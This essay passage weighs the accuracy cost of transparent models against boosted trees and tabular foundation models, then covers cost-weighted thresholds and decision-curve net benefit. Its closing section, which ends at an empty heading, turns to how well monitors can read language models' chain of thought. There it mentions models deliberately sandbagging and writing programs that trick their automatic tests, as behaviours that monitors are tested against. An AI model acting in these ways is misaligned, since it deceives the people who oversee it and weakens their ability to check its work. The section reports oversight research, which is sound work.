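The strongest transparent model in recent comparisons is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM). This is the kind of additive model, made of curves and heat maps, that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared it on 24 real datasets with LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs for training boosted trees. The EBM's mean AUC was 0.9080, LightGBM's was 0.9094, and XGBoost's was within 0.0001 of the EBM's.

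A difference of 0.0014 would not matter to most deployers, but the EBMs had 2,278 components on average. That number somewhat overstates how hard they are to read, because it grows with the lookup tables behind the curves, and a person can take in a curve at a glance. The EBMs are still far from a table that a doctor could use at the bedside. The paper's own compact models had roughly 100 components, and they trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 across all 40 of its datasets, including 16 synthetic ones.

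Removing the heat maps also reduces accuracy. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found that additive models with only one curve per variable are less accurate than XGBoost. As a compromise, it proposes letting a variable have different curves under different conditions, such as one for working days and another for weekends. This closed a median of 31 per cent of the accuracy gap in classification and 37 per cent in regression. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, allowing more conditions raised the share closed from 62 to 85 per cent, but roughly doubled the number of conditional effects a person has to read.

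Deployers cannot rely on a general ranking to choose a transparent model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, which hospitals and banks mostly predict, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and the order changed from one dataset to the next. Dataset size, the balance of outcomes and other measurable properties did not reliably predict which method would do best.

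### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons use boosted trees as the benchmark for the highest accuracy, but tabular foundation models have made that choice unsafe. These are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, and the best-known series is TabPFN. The deployer gives the model past cases along with a new one, and it predicts the new outcome without further training.

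In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had a mean score of 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, reports their usual lead as two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher mean AUC than CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark in which TabPFN-2.5 clearly beat tuned trees, and another in which an earlier version performed poorly when the features changed after training.

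The results on clinical data are more mixed. These are scores from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026):

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

TabPFN-3's leads on the first two datasets are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores, but XGBoost's leads on the two intensive-care datasets far exceed them.

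If EBMs roughly match boosted trees, and TabPFN beats boosted trees by two or three points, a deployer with suitable data might now lose that much by choosing an EBM instead of TabPFN. This is a rough inference, because the figures come from different datasets. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a direct comparison, reported in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They tested ten models on data from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey, using each model to identify those who had already had a heart attack.

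With all 39 features, every model had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of those features partly revealed the outcome, because doctors often diagnose heart disease or order a chest scan after a heart attack. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05. The EBM then scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for a foundation model called TabICL and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM was within that margin of every other model. Removing the two features changed the AUC about eleven times as much as the choice among the ten models did.

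This result may not carry over to other clinical data. Survey answers are noisy, and the theory of large Rashomon sets predicts a small gap on noisy data. An opaque model might have a larger advantage on precise laboratory measurements. TabPFN also used samples of only 10,000 people at a time, which probably reduced its accuracy.

### Images, free text and long records

Rudin's argument is strongest when each column in the dataset is a meaningful variable. In image data, each column is a pixel, and a single pixel provides almost no information about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, so a short rule about pixels is useless.

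Rudin describes an alternative called a prototype network. During training, it selects parts of the training images, such as a blue jay's head, as typical of each class. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each of these prototypes and classifies the image using a weighted sum of the similarities. According to Rudin, who helped develop the method, these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though they are harder to train.

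These models mainly lose some transparency. A person can read the final sum, but a neural network still computes the similarities. A radiologist could see that the model had matched a shadow to a typical tumour without learning why it treated the two as alike. Seeing the match could still expose some serious mistakes. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays, which identifies the type of machine. A prototype showing that word would have revealed the problem.

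In another design, the network first estimates named concepts, such as whether there is fluid around the lung, and then applies a simple rule to those estimates. A doctor can read the rule and correct a wrong estimate. But the rule can use only the concepts on its list, so the model loses accuracy if the image contains useful information that none of them covers. A longer list recovers some of this, but someone has to label more images, and the rule becomes harder to read.

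Free text and long medical records present a similar problem. A scoring table needs columns, so someone has to reduce a doctor's notes or ten years of test results to a few facts, and the table cannot use anything that person leaves out. An opaque model can take the notes directly as input.

Transparent models can sometimes work with text. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced, and correcting these improved accuracy by much more. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. But this took a lot of expert work, and repair tickets are probably easier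 to reduce to columns than a patient's whole history.

### How limits on size affect different groups

A short model can also treat some groups worse than a longer one would. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) measured this for scoring tables. Given limits on errors and on the number of non-zero coefficients, an optimisation program found the table that most favoured each of two groups and proved that no other table within the limits favoured that group more. The main measure was statistical parity, the difference between the two groups in how often the model predicts the outcome.

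The error limit is the best table's error rate plus a fraction of the gap between that rate and the error rate of a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. If the best table is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the rule in 30 per cent, the "1%" limit allows 20.1 per cent errors and the "20%" limit allows 22 per cent.

For credit-card customers in Taiwan, tables with up to 15 coefficients that met the 1% limit ranged from predicting default 16 percentage points more often for women than for men to predicting it 6 points more often for men. A bank could choose between these with almost no loss of accuracy on the training data. With only nine coefficients, no table met the 1% limit. Under the 10% limit, the nine-coefficient tables predicted default between 0.9 and 12.4 points more often for women, on average.

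The researchers call this discrimination certifiably inevitable, which is too strong. The 0.9 is an average over five random samples, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so some samples probably allowed a table that favoured women.

The result is clearer for reoffending, where every table with five coefficients and the 20% limit predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for other defendants, by at least 18.7 points on average. On US income data, tables with fewer than 20 coefficients always predicted high incomes more often for men. But among people who actually had high incomes, some tables predicted them more often for women, so the conclusion depends on the measure of fairness.

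These experiments trained models and measured their fairness on the same 500 cases, so the exact numbers may not hold for new people. The type of model also matters. On the credit-card data, decision diagrams (trees whose branches can rejoin) could favour either sex with only four decision points, although each point was a weighted sum, which made it harder to read. If a short table treats one group badly, a deployer should try a longer table or another type of transparent model before concluding that transparency is the cause.

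### Patients whom no near-equal model selects

Comparing two models also cannot reveal people whom both of them miss. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, studied this in programmes with limited places. Suppose 50 of 100 patients qualify for a programme with 25 places, and a model fills 21 of the places with patients who qualify. The number of selections that do exactly as well is

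C(50, 21) × C(50, 4) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Models of nearly equal accuracy produce very few of these selections, because they tend to put the same patients at the top.

The researchers tested this on synthetic data modelled on the records of a large US hospital. They generated near-equal models in four ways, using both scoring systems and neural networks, and gave places to the patients with the highest predicted risk. In one setting, about 320 of 1,000 patients qualified for 250 places, so each model had to leave out at least 70 of them. Depending on the method, 15 to 30 per cent of the qualified patients got no place under any of the models, even though different models could have left out different people.

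The models also selected Black patients who were sicker than the white patients they selected. Even in the fairest selection from any near-equal model, the Black patients had 1.12 times as many chronic illnesses as the white patients. An equally useful selection could have lowered this ratio to 0.86.

No hospital could have made that ideal selection at the time, because it requires knowing who will become ill. Jain and colleagues accept this and recommend collecting more information about patients. If every model trained on the existing data ranks a patient low, replacing an opaque model with an equally accurate transparent one will probably not help that patient.

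### Testing for a gap on one's own data

A deployer can measure the gap in five steps:

1. Remove features that record consequences of the outcome, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did. Set aside test cases, ideally from a later period than the training data.
2. Choose the measure of accuracy and the largest gap that would not matter, before seeing any results.
3. Train several models of each kind with equal care. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simplest and adding complexity gradually, which shows how much each addition gains. The opaque models should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model.
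4. Pick the best transparent model and the best opaque model using a separate set of validation cases. Choosing them on the test cases would flatter whichever models got lucky.
5. Run both on the same test cases and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

For error rates, the last step needs only two counts. Let b be the number of cases that only the transparent model gets wrong, c the number that only the opaque model gets wrong, and n the number of test cases. The gap and its approximate 95 per cent interval are

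(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a bank tests two models on 10,000 loans. The first model alone is right on 400 of them, and the second alone is right on 360. The gap in accuracy is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.94. If the bank had decided that a gap below one point would not matter, it can treat the models as equally accurate. With 2,000 loans and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.6, and the bank would need more test cases to rule out a gap that matters. For AUC, the bank can get an interval by repeatedly resampling the test cases, recalculating the difference between the models each time, and taking the middle 95 per cent of the results.

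The deployer should then compare the models for each important group, at the cut-off it will use. In the heart-attack study, with the same cut-off for both sexes, the EBM detected 75 per cent of the women's heart attacks and 89 per cent of the men's. XGBoost had almost the same disparity, so comparing only overall scores would not have revealed it. Separate cut-offs for men and women nearly removed the disparity in both models, with slightly more false alarms, so fixing it did not require a transparent model.

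Estimates for small groups are imprecise. If a group has only 100 true cases and a model finds 80 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its true positive rate is about 72 to 88 per cent. A hospital or bank may have to pool several years of records to tell whether one model serves that group worse than another.

Finally, someone who knows the field should read the transparent model and look for patterns like the one for asthma. If correcting such a pattern lowers the test score, the deployer should not count that drop as accuracy given up for transparency.

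## Converting errors into costs

As with the pneumonia rule sets, a model that makes more errors can still do less harm, so a percentage point of accuracy has no fixed value. Ten extra errors per 1,000 patients do little harm if they keep people in hospital for an unnecessary night, but a great deal if they send home people with fatal pneumonia.

Comparing models by accuracy alone treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, in criminal sentencing, this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUC was the most common at the third, which covers health.

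### The threshold probability

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of being ill, and a hospital must decide whether to treat. Let C_FP be the cost of treating a healthy patient and C_FN the cost of leaving an ill one untreated, both compared with the correct decision. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of being wrong multiplied by the chance of being wrong:

treat: (1 − p) × C_FP

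do not treat: p × C_FN

The two are equal when p is

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold probability, p*, is the probability of illness above which treating is the better choice. It equals C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the harm of an unnecessary treatment and C_FN is the harm of a missed illness. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The ratio of harms can also be worked out from the threshold, since C_FP/C_FN equals p*/(1 − p*). A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10 per cent is counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

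Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much treatment helps an ill patient and H is how much it harms a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B as C_FN and H as C_FP. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers cases where a further test is available. The doctor then has two thresholds, and should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the higher one and test in between.

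*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference in machine learning. It gives the example of a card company that loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2 per cent of any legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the company $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the company should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 per cent, and a $2,000 payment when it exceeds about 3 per cent. It should therefore refuse some large payments that are probably legitimate.

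Elkan recommends training a model as usual and then applying the threshold to its probabilities. This doesn't work for a rule list that answers only yes or no, such as the three rules for predicting arrests. Its developer has to include the costs during training, for example by weighting each negative case by p*/(1 − p*).

A hospital also needs to know which event the model's probability refers to. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1 per cent of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, put the threshold at a 10 per cent risk of heart attack, where the drug prevents as much harm as it causes. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own view of the side effect:

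threshold = v × H / R

Here H is the chance of the side effect, R is the relative reduction in risk, and v is how bad the patient considers the side effect compared with the heart attack. A patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack has a threshold of 20 per cent. If the model instead predicts whether a disease is present, and only a fifth of untreated patients with that disease have a heart attack, these thresholds are five times as high.

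### Net benefit

To compare two models, a deployer has to add up their results over many patients. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives when the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least p*, and n is the number of patients. The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. The formula has no separate term for missed patients because the number of ill patients is fixed, so each extra true positive means one fewer missed patient.

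Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and p* is 10 per cent, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 20 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 89% |
| Net benefit | 0.058 | 0.070 |

Model B finds 20 more ill patients than model A but raises 70 more false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the extra false alarms offset about 8 of those 20 patients, leaving B ahead by the equivalent of about 12 ill patients per 1,000. Expected cost also favors B, even though B makes almost twice as many errors. With a cost of 9 per miss and 1 per false alarm, A's 40 misses and 20 false alarms cost 40 × 9 + 20 = 380, while B's 20 misses and 90 false alarms cost 20 × 9 + 90 = 270.

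A net benefit of 0.070 is as good as finding 7 ill patients per 100 with no false alarms. Real values can be much lower. In *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), the two best methods on data from the Framingham heart study reached about 0.020, or 2 patients per 100.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve is a graph of a model's net benefit at each threshold probability. It usually includes two lines for managing without a model. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. If π is the share of patients who are ill, treating everybody has a net benefit of

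π − (1 − π) × p*/(1 − p*)

This line falls as the threshold rises. It reaches zero where the threshold equals π, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. In the example above, the threshold equals π, so treating all 1,000 patients would do as much harm to the 900 healthy ones as good to the 100 ill ones. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines there.

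The hospital should decide which thresholds are reasonable before it looks at the curve. Vickers and colleagues use the example of prostate biopsy, and they think nobody should demand a risk above 20 per cent before agreeing to one. Their hypothetical model does better than the alternatives at most thresholds up to 20 per cent. At a threshold of 10 per cent, using it is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. Below 2 or 3 per cent, doctors would do better to biopsy everyone. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a real model for diagnosing a heart-valve defect that was slightly worse than treating everyone at thresholds below about 23 per cent.

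Some researchers instead use the curve to choose the threshold. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a cancer model that looks best at thresholds between 25 and 50 per cent, so a careless author recommends using it there. But doctors typically biopsy at around 10 per cent, where using the model does more harm than biopsying everyone.

Net benefit also depends on calibration, which AUC does not measure. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that shows the net benefit the model would have if its probabilities were corrected. The second curve helps when comparing a transparent model with an opaque one, since the gap between them may come from poor calibration, which is often easy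 to fix.

A cost-based threshold does not apply when the number of places is fixed. A hospital with 20 intensive-care beds has to fill them with the 20 patients who need them most, wherever that puts the cut-off. According to Flores and colleagues, the hospital can then compare models by counting the true cases among each model's top 20 patients.

### Whose costs, and in what unit

Net benefit requires only the ratio of the two costs, which helps when harms have no market price. A doctor can say how many biopsies would be worth doing to find one cancer, without putting a dollar value on a missed one. An answer of ten implies a threshold of 10 per cent.

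The ratio does not show whether a better model is worth the trouble of using it. To judge this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If the answer is 200, the burden of testing is 1/200, or 0.005, and the deployer subtracts this from the net benefit. If a model needs an extra blood sample, the subtraction might erase its small advantage over a model that doesn't.

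The right ratio also depends on whose costs count. A patient with young children may worry most about missing a cancer, while an older patient may care more about avoiding surgery. A hospital that pays for beds but not for the consequences of a missed illness has a different ratio again. Suppose patients consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, but it is only three times as bad for the hospital's budget. By the patients' ratio, model A's errors cost 380 and model B's 270. By the hospital's ratio, A's cost 140 and B's 150, so the hospital would choose A, which is worse for its patients. No calculation can settle whose ratio to use, so the deployer should state whose costs it counted and check whether anyone else's would change the choice.

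### Rare catastrophes

A very rare error can account for most of the expected cost if it is bad enough, but a test may contain no examples of it. If no catastrophe occurs in 1,000 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If one catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, that rate would add the equivalent of three false alarms per patient. The measured errors of models A and B are equivalent to only 0.38 and 0.27 false alarms per patient, so the unmeasured cost might be far larger than the measured cost. More test cases would help, as would looking for dangerous patterns directly, which is easier in a transparent model.

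The choice of measure can also help a little. Flores and colleagues show that log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, gives extra weight to decisions where one error is far worse than the other. If an ill patient gets a predicted risk of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the squared error rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. Log loss therefore penalises a model for being confidently wrong, but it does not account for which patients would suffer most.

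### One model, thousands of errors

Expected cost adds up the harm from each error separately, so by that measure 100 errors are equally bad whether 100 doctors make one each or one model makes them all. But errors from a single model tend to occur together. The pneumonia network, for example, might have sent asthmatic patients home at every hospital that used it.

Suppose a model decides n cases and has an error rate of e. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total number of errors is

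√(n × e × (1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 patients and an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of errors is 100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will usually be between 80 and 120. A correlation of just 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation to about 100, so the hospitals might see very few errors or several hundred.

If 300 errors do exactly three times as much harm as 100, whether they share a cause makes no difference to the expected cost. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance because too many patients come back at once for the hospital to treat, or because a bank's losses exhaust its capital. Shared errors also make second opinions less useful, since another hospital using the same model will repeat the first one's mistake. But a single correction can fix all of them, so the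 harm they do depends heavily on how soon someone notices the pattern. A deployer can account for shared errors by estimating the total harm one serious hidden flaw in the model would cause, and multiplying that by a rough probability that the model has one.

### Trying a range of costs

Since nobody knows the exact cost ratio, a deployer should check whether the choice changes over the plausible range. These are the net benefits in the worked example:

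| One miss equals | p* | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 false alarms | 2% | 0.060 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 0.055 | 0.058 | −0.125 |
| 2 false alarms | 33% | 0.050 | 0.035 | −0.350 |
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 0.040 | −0.010 | −0.800 |

In the last row, where both errors count equally, A leads by 0.05, which matches its five-point lead in accuracy. The two models tie when a miss is 70/20 = 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because B's 70 extra false alarms are then as bad as A's 20 extra misses. The hospital therefore only needs to decide whether a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is much easier than settling on an exact ratio.

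This table treats each model's answers as fixed, as they would be for a yes-or-no rule. If the models give probabilities, the hospital has to recount the true and false positives at each threshold, as a decision curve does. It should also vary the share of patients who are ill. If 5 per cent of patients were ill instead of 10, and each model still caught the same share of ill patients and wrongly flagged the same share of healthy ones, the tie would move to about 7.4 false alarms per miss.

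*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applies a similar analysis to a monitor that flags a language model's draft replies to customers when they may name the wrong person. Munigety assumes that 2 per cent of drafts contain this error, that each error costs $50 if it reaches a customer, and that checking a correct draft costs $0.42. The cost per 1,000 drafts is $1,000 without the monitor and $8.96 with it. The same monitor settings remain the best for error rates from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and the monitor is worth using as long as an error costs more than $0.05.

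These figures leave out the cost of checking drafts that contain an error, which at $0.42 each would add about $8 and nearly double the total. Elkan warns about mistakes like this and advises measuring every outcome from the same baseline. The correction is small next to the $991 saving. However, Munigety's costs are assumptions, and the monitor's near-perfect performance comes from a narrow test on GPT-2, a small, old model.

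If the best model changes within the plausible range of thresholds, a deployer may want to compare the models' average expected costs. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, is equivalent to expected cost averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 100 per cent. Critics object that this includes thresholds no doctor would use, so Flores and colleagues derive a version that covers only a chosen range, such as 5 to 20 per cent.

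Averaging net benefit itself is riskier, because net benefit always counts a true positive as 1. Millard and colleagues show that this is appropriate only if finding an ill patient is worth the same at every threshold. It often isn't, because different thresholds may apply to different treatments or age groups. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) proposes rescaling the curve and weighting its thresholds for models that guide several treatments, but the deployer must then also justify the weights.

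### Criticism of net benefit

Pooling different groups of patients can favour the wrong choice even at a single threshold, according to *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers, Ben Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg, also wrote the 2019 guide with Vickers, so this criticism comes partly from the method's supporters.

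In their example, two groups of equal size have the same threshold, but treatment improves an ill person's quality of life by 60 points in the first group and by 45 in the second. Treating everyone is slightly better overall than using the model, even though pooled net benefit is higher with the model (0.4693) than with treating everyone (0.4667). The model misses more ill people in the first group than in the second, and each miss does more harm there. Compared with treating everyone, it lowers quality of life by an average of 1.04 points per person in the first group and raises it by only 1.02 in the second.

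Pooling groups can reverse the ranking of the choices only if the model helps one group and harms another, so a deployer should first calculate net benefit for each large group. If net benefit favours different choices in different groups, Wang and colleagues calculate how much greater the value of treatment would have to be in one group than in the other to overturn the pooled result.

They tried this on SCORE2, a European model of heart risk, at a threshold of 3 per cent, which they chose because the results for men and women were opposite there. Among women, using SCORE2 was better than treating everyone, but among men it was worse. The pooled result favoured SCORE2, and would be wrong only if treatment was worth more than 2.16 times as much to men as to women. Trial data suggested a ratio of 1.87, so the result held, but not by a wide margin.

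Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg argued in 2017 that separate conclusions for subgroups need compelling evidence, since data on each group are often limited. Wang and colleagues agree that the pooled figure is a reasonable starting point when the estimates for each group are imprecise. They also expect that correcting SCORE2's calibration would remove the conflict between men and women. But expressing net benefit in another unit does not solve the problem, which they show also affects the measure proposed in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024).

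Researchers also disagree about how statistical uncertainty should affect the choice. Several have proposed confidence intervals and significance tests for net benefit. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues replied in a 2023 paper, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected value, whatever the p value. The 2019 guide compares this to choosing between two bus routes, where a person in a hurry should take the one that has averaged 30 minutes over the one that has averaged 35, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This is convincing when the options are otherwise equal and waiting is impossible. But a hospital that could collect another year of data first should consider how uncertain the estimate is, and the guide accepts that intervals can help show whether more research is needed.

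A decision curve also assumes that doctors will act on the model's predictions. An intensive-care study, *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model*, found that adding a blood measurement to a model raised its net benefit. It cautions that a higher net benefit cannot show whether taking the measurement would change care or improve outcomes. Finding out would require a trial like the one the 1997 pneumonia study proposed.

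## What readable reasoning costs in language models

A hospital can compare a scoring table with a neural network by running both on the same patients and counting the errors. Language models are harder to compare, because the one whose reasoning is easier to check may be just as accurate but use more computation or take longer to answer. The benefit of readable reasoning is also harder to judge. Anyone can tell that a scoring table is readable, but a language model's fluent reasoning may leave out information that a monitor needs.

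### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 paper on evaluating monitorability introduced a set of tests that the company and some outside researchers now use. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor, usually another language model, answers a question about what it did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
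- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks where researchers can reliably check some property of the result, such as whether a program solves the problem or merely tricks its automatic tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

The researchers also vary what the monitor can see. Besides the task, it gets the model's chain of thought, its actions (the final answer and any tools it used), or both. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than those that see only actions.

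The score is g-mean², the product of the monitor's true positive and true negative rates. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0 because one of those rates is 0. A monitor that flips a coin has 0.5 for both rates and scores 0.25, the usual baseline for guessing.

A more common measure, F1, would mislead here because it depends on how often the model misbehaves:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

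TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of bad cases and flags 10 per cent of good ones, and we test it on two sets of 1,000 cases.

| | 500 bad cases | 50 bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases caught | 400 | 40 |
| Bad cases missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.72 |

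The monitor tells good cases from bad equally well in both columns, but F1 falls by half. If a developer used F1 to compare two language models, the better-behaved one would tend to look harder to monitor.

Before using a monitor, a deployer still has to account for the base rate, which g-mean² leaves out. In the last column, 95 of the 135 flags are false alarms. The deployer also has to consider how harmful each kind of error is, because g-mean² treats missed errors and false alarms alike. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 20 per cent of correct cases also scores 0.72. If 20 cases in 1,000 contain an error, this monitor misses two fewer errors than the one in the table but raises 98 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed error is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

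### A worked hint test

Suppose researchers ask a language model the same medical question 100 times, and it chooses answer A, which is wrong, 10 times. They then add a sentence claiming that most of the user's colleagues believe A is correct, and ask another 100 times. This time the model chooses A in 50 of the runs. Nobody can tell which of those 50 answers the hint caused, because the model would have chosen A about 10 times anyway. The score therefore works with totals:

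1. The hint raised the share of A answers from 0.10 to 0.50, an effect of 0.40. It therefore caused at least 0.40/0.50, or 80 per cent, of the A answers in the hinted runs.
2. The monitor flags 32 of those 50 answers as influenced by the hint, or 64 per cent. A good monitor should flag at least 80 per cent, so its true positive rate is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. (The rate cannot go above 1.)
3. In the 50 hinted runs where the model did not choose A, the monitor wrongly flags 5, a true negative rate of 0.90. In the 100 runs without the hint it also flags 5, a rate of 0.95.
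4. The score combines the two true negative rates as a geometric mean: 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.95) = 0.74.

Dividing by the size of the effect lets a monitor that guesses score well above 0.25, so a high score on a weak hint means very little. A coin-flipping monitor would score 0.31 in this example. If the hint had caused only a fifth of the A answers, a monitor that flagged a fifth of all runs at random would score 0.80.

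Weak hints also produce noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that they run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, so about half of the hints that do nothing will appear to have a small effect by chance. Their 2025 paper kept questions with such hints. The newer method uses 18 runs from each group to decide whether the hint worked and the other 12 to calculate the score. It counts a question only if the effect in the 18 runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error.

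This correction overturned one of the paper's own results. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), monitorability had seemed to drop late in a model's training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that was no longer happening. Under the new method, too few questions are valid at that stage to report a score. But the method also discards many real influences. With 18 runs in each group, a hint that raises the share of A answers from 10 to 30 per cent will be discarded more often than not. A hospital worried about subtle influences would need many more runs per question.

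### Paying with computation

Models are generally easier to monitor when they write longer chains of thought, so a deployer can improve monitorability by using more computation. OpenAI reported in a 2025 paper that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation in total, and this extra computation is a monitorability tax. The smaller model is probably easier to monitor because it can do less in a single pass, so it has to write down more of its intermediate steps.

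The computation for each answer is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the length of its output. If the smaller model is a quarter of the size but writes six times as much, each case costs 1.5 times as much to run. Many deployers could easily afford this. If the larger model costs 2 cents per case and the smaller one 3 cents, using the smaller one adds $100 to the cost of processing 10,000 loan applications, and a single bad loan can cost far more than that. Delay may be the bigger problem. A bank deciding whether to block a card payment can't wait another minute for the model's answer, though a doctor who will review a scan tomorrow can.

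The two models may also perform equally well only on average. Smaller models usually know fewer facts, and no amount of reasoning will make up for never having learned about a rare drug interaction. A hospital should check that the smaller model does as well as the larger one on the hospital's own cases, just as it would test a transparent model against an opaque one.

The 2025 paper found two other ways to improve monitoring with extra computation. A weak monitor checking a stronger model does better when the monitor reasons for longer, and it gains more from the extra time if it can read the stronger model's chain of thought. It also helps to ask the model follow-up questions about its answer and give the monitor the model's reasoning from its replies. A deployer could do both without switching models, so neither needs to reduce accuracy.

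### Saving computation with shorter reasoning

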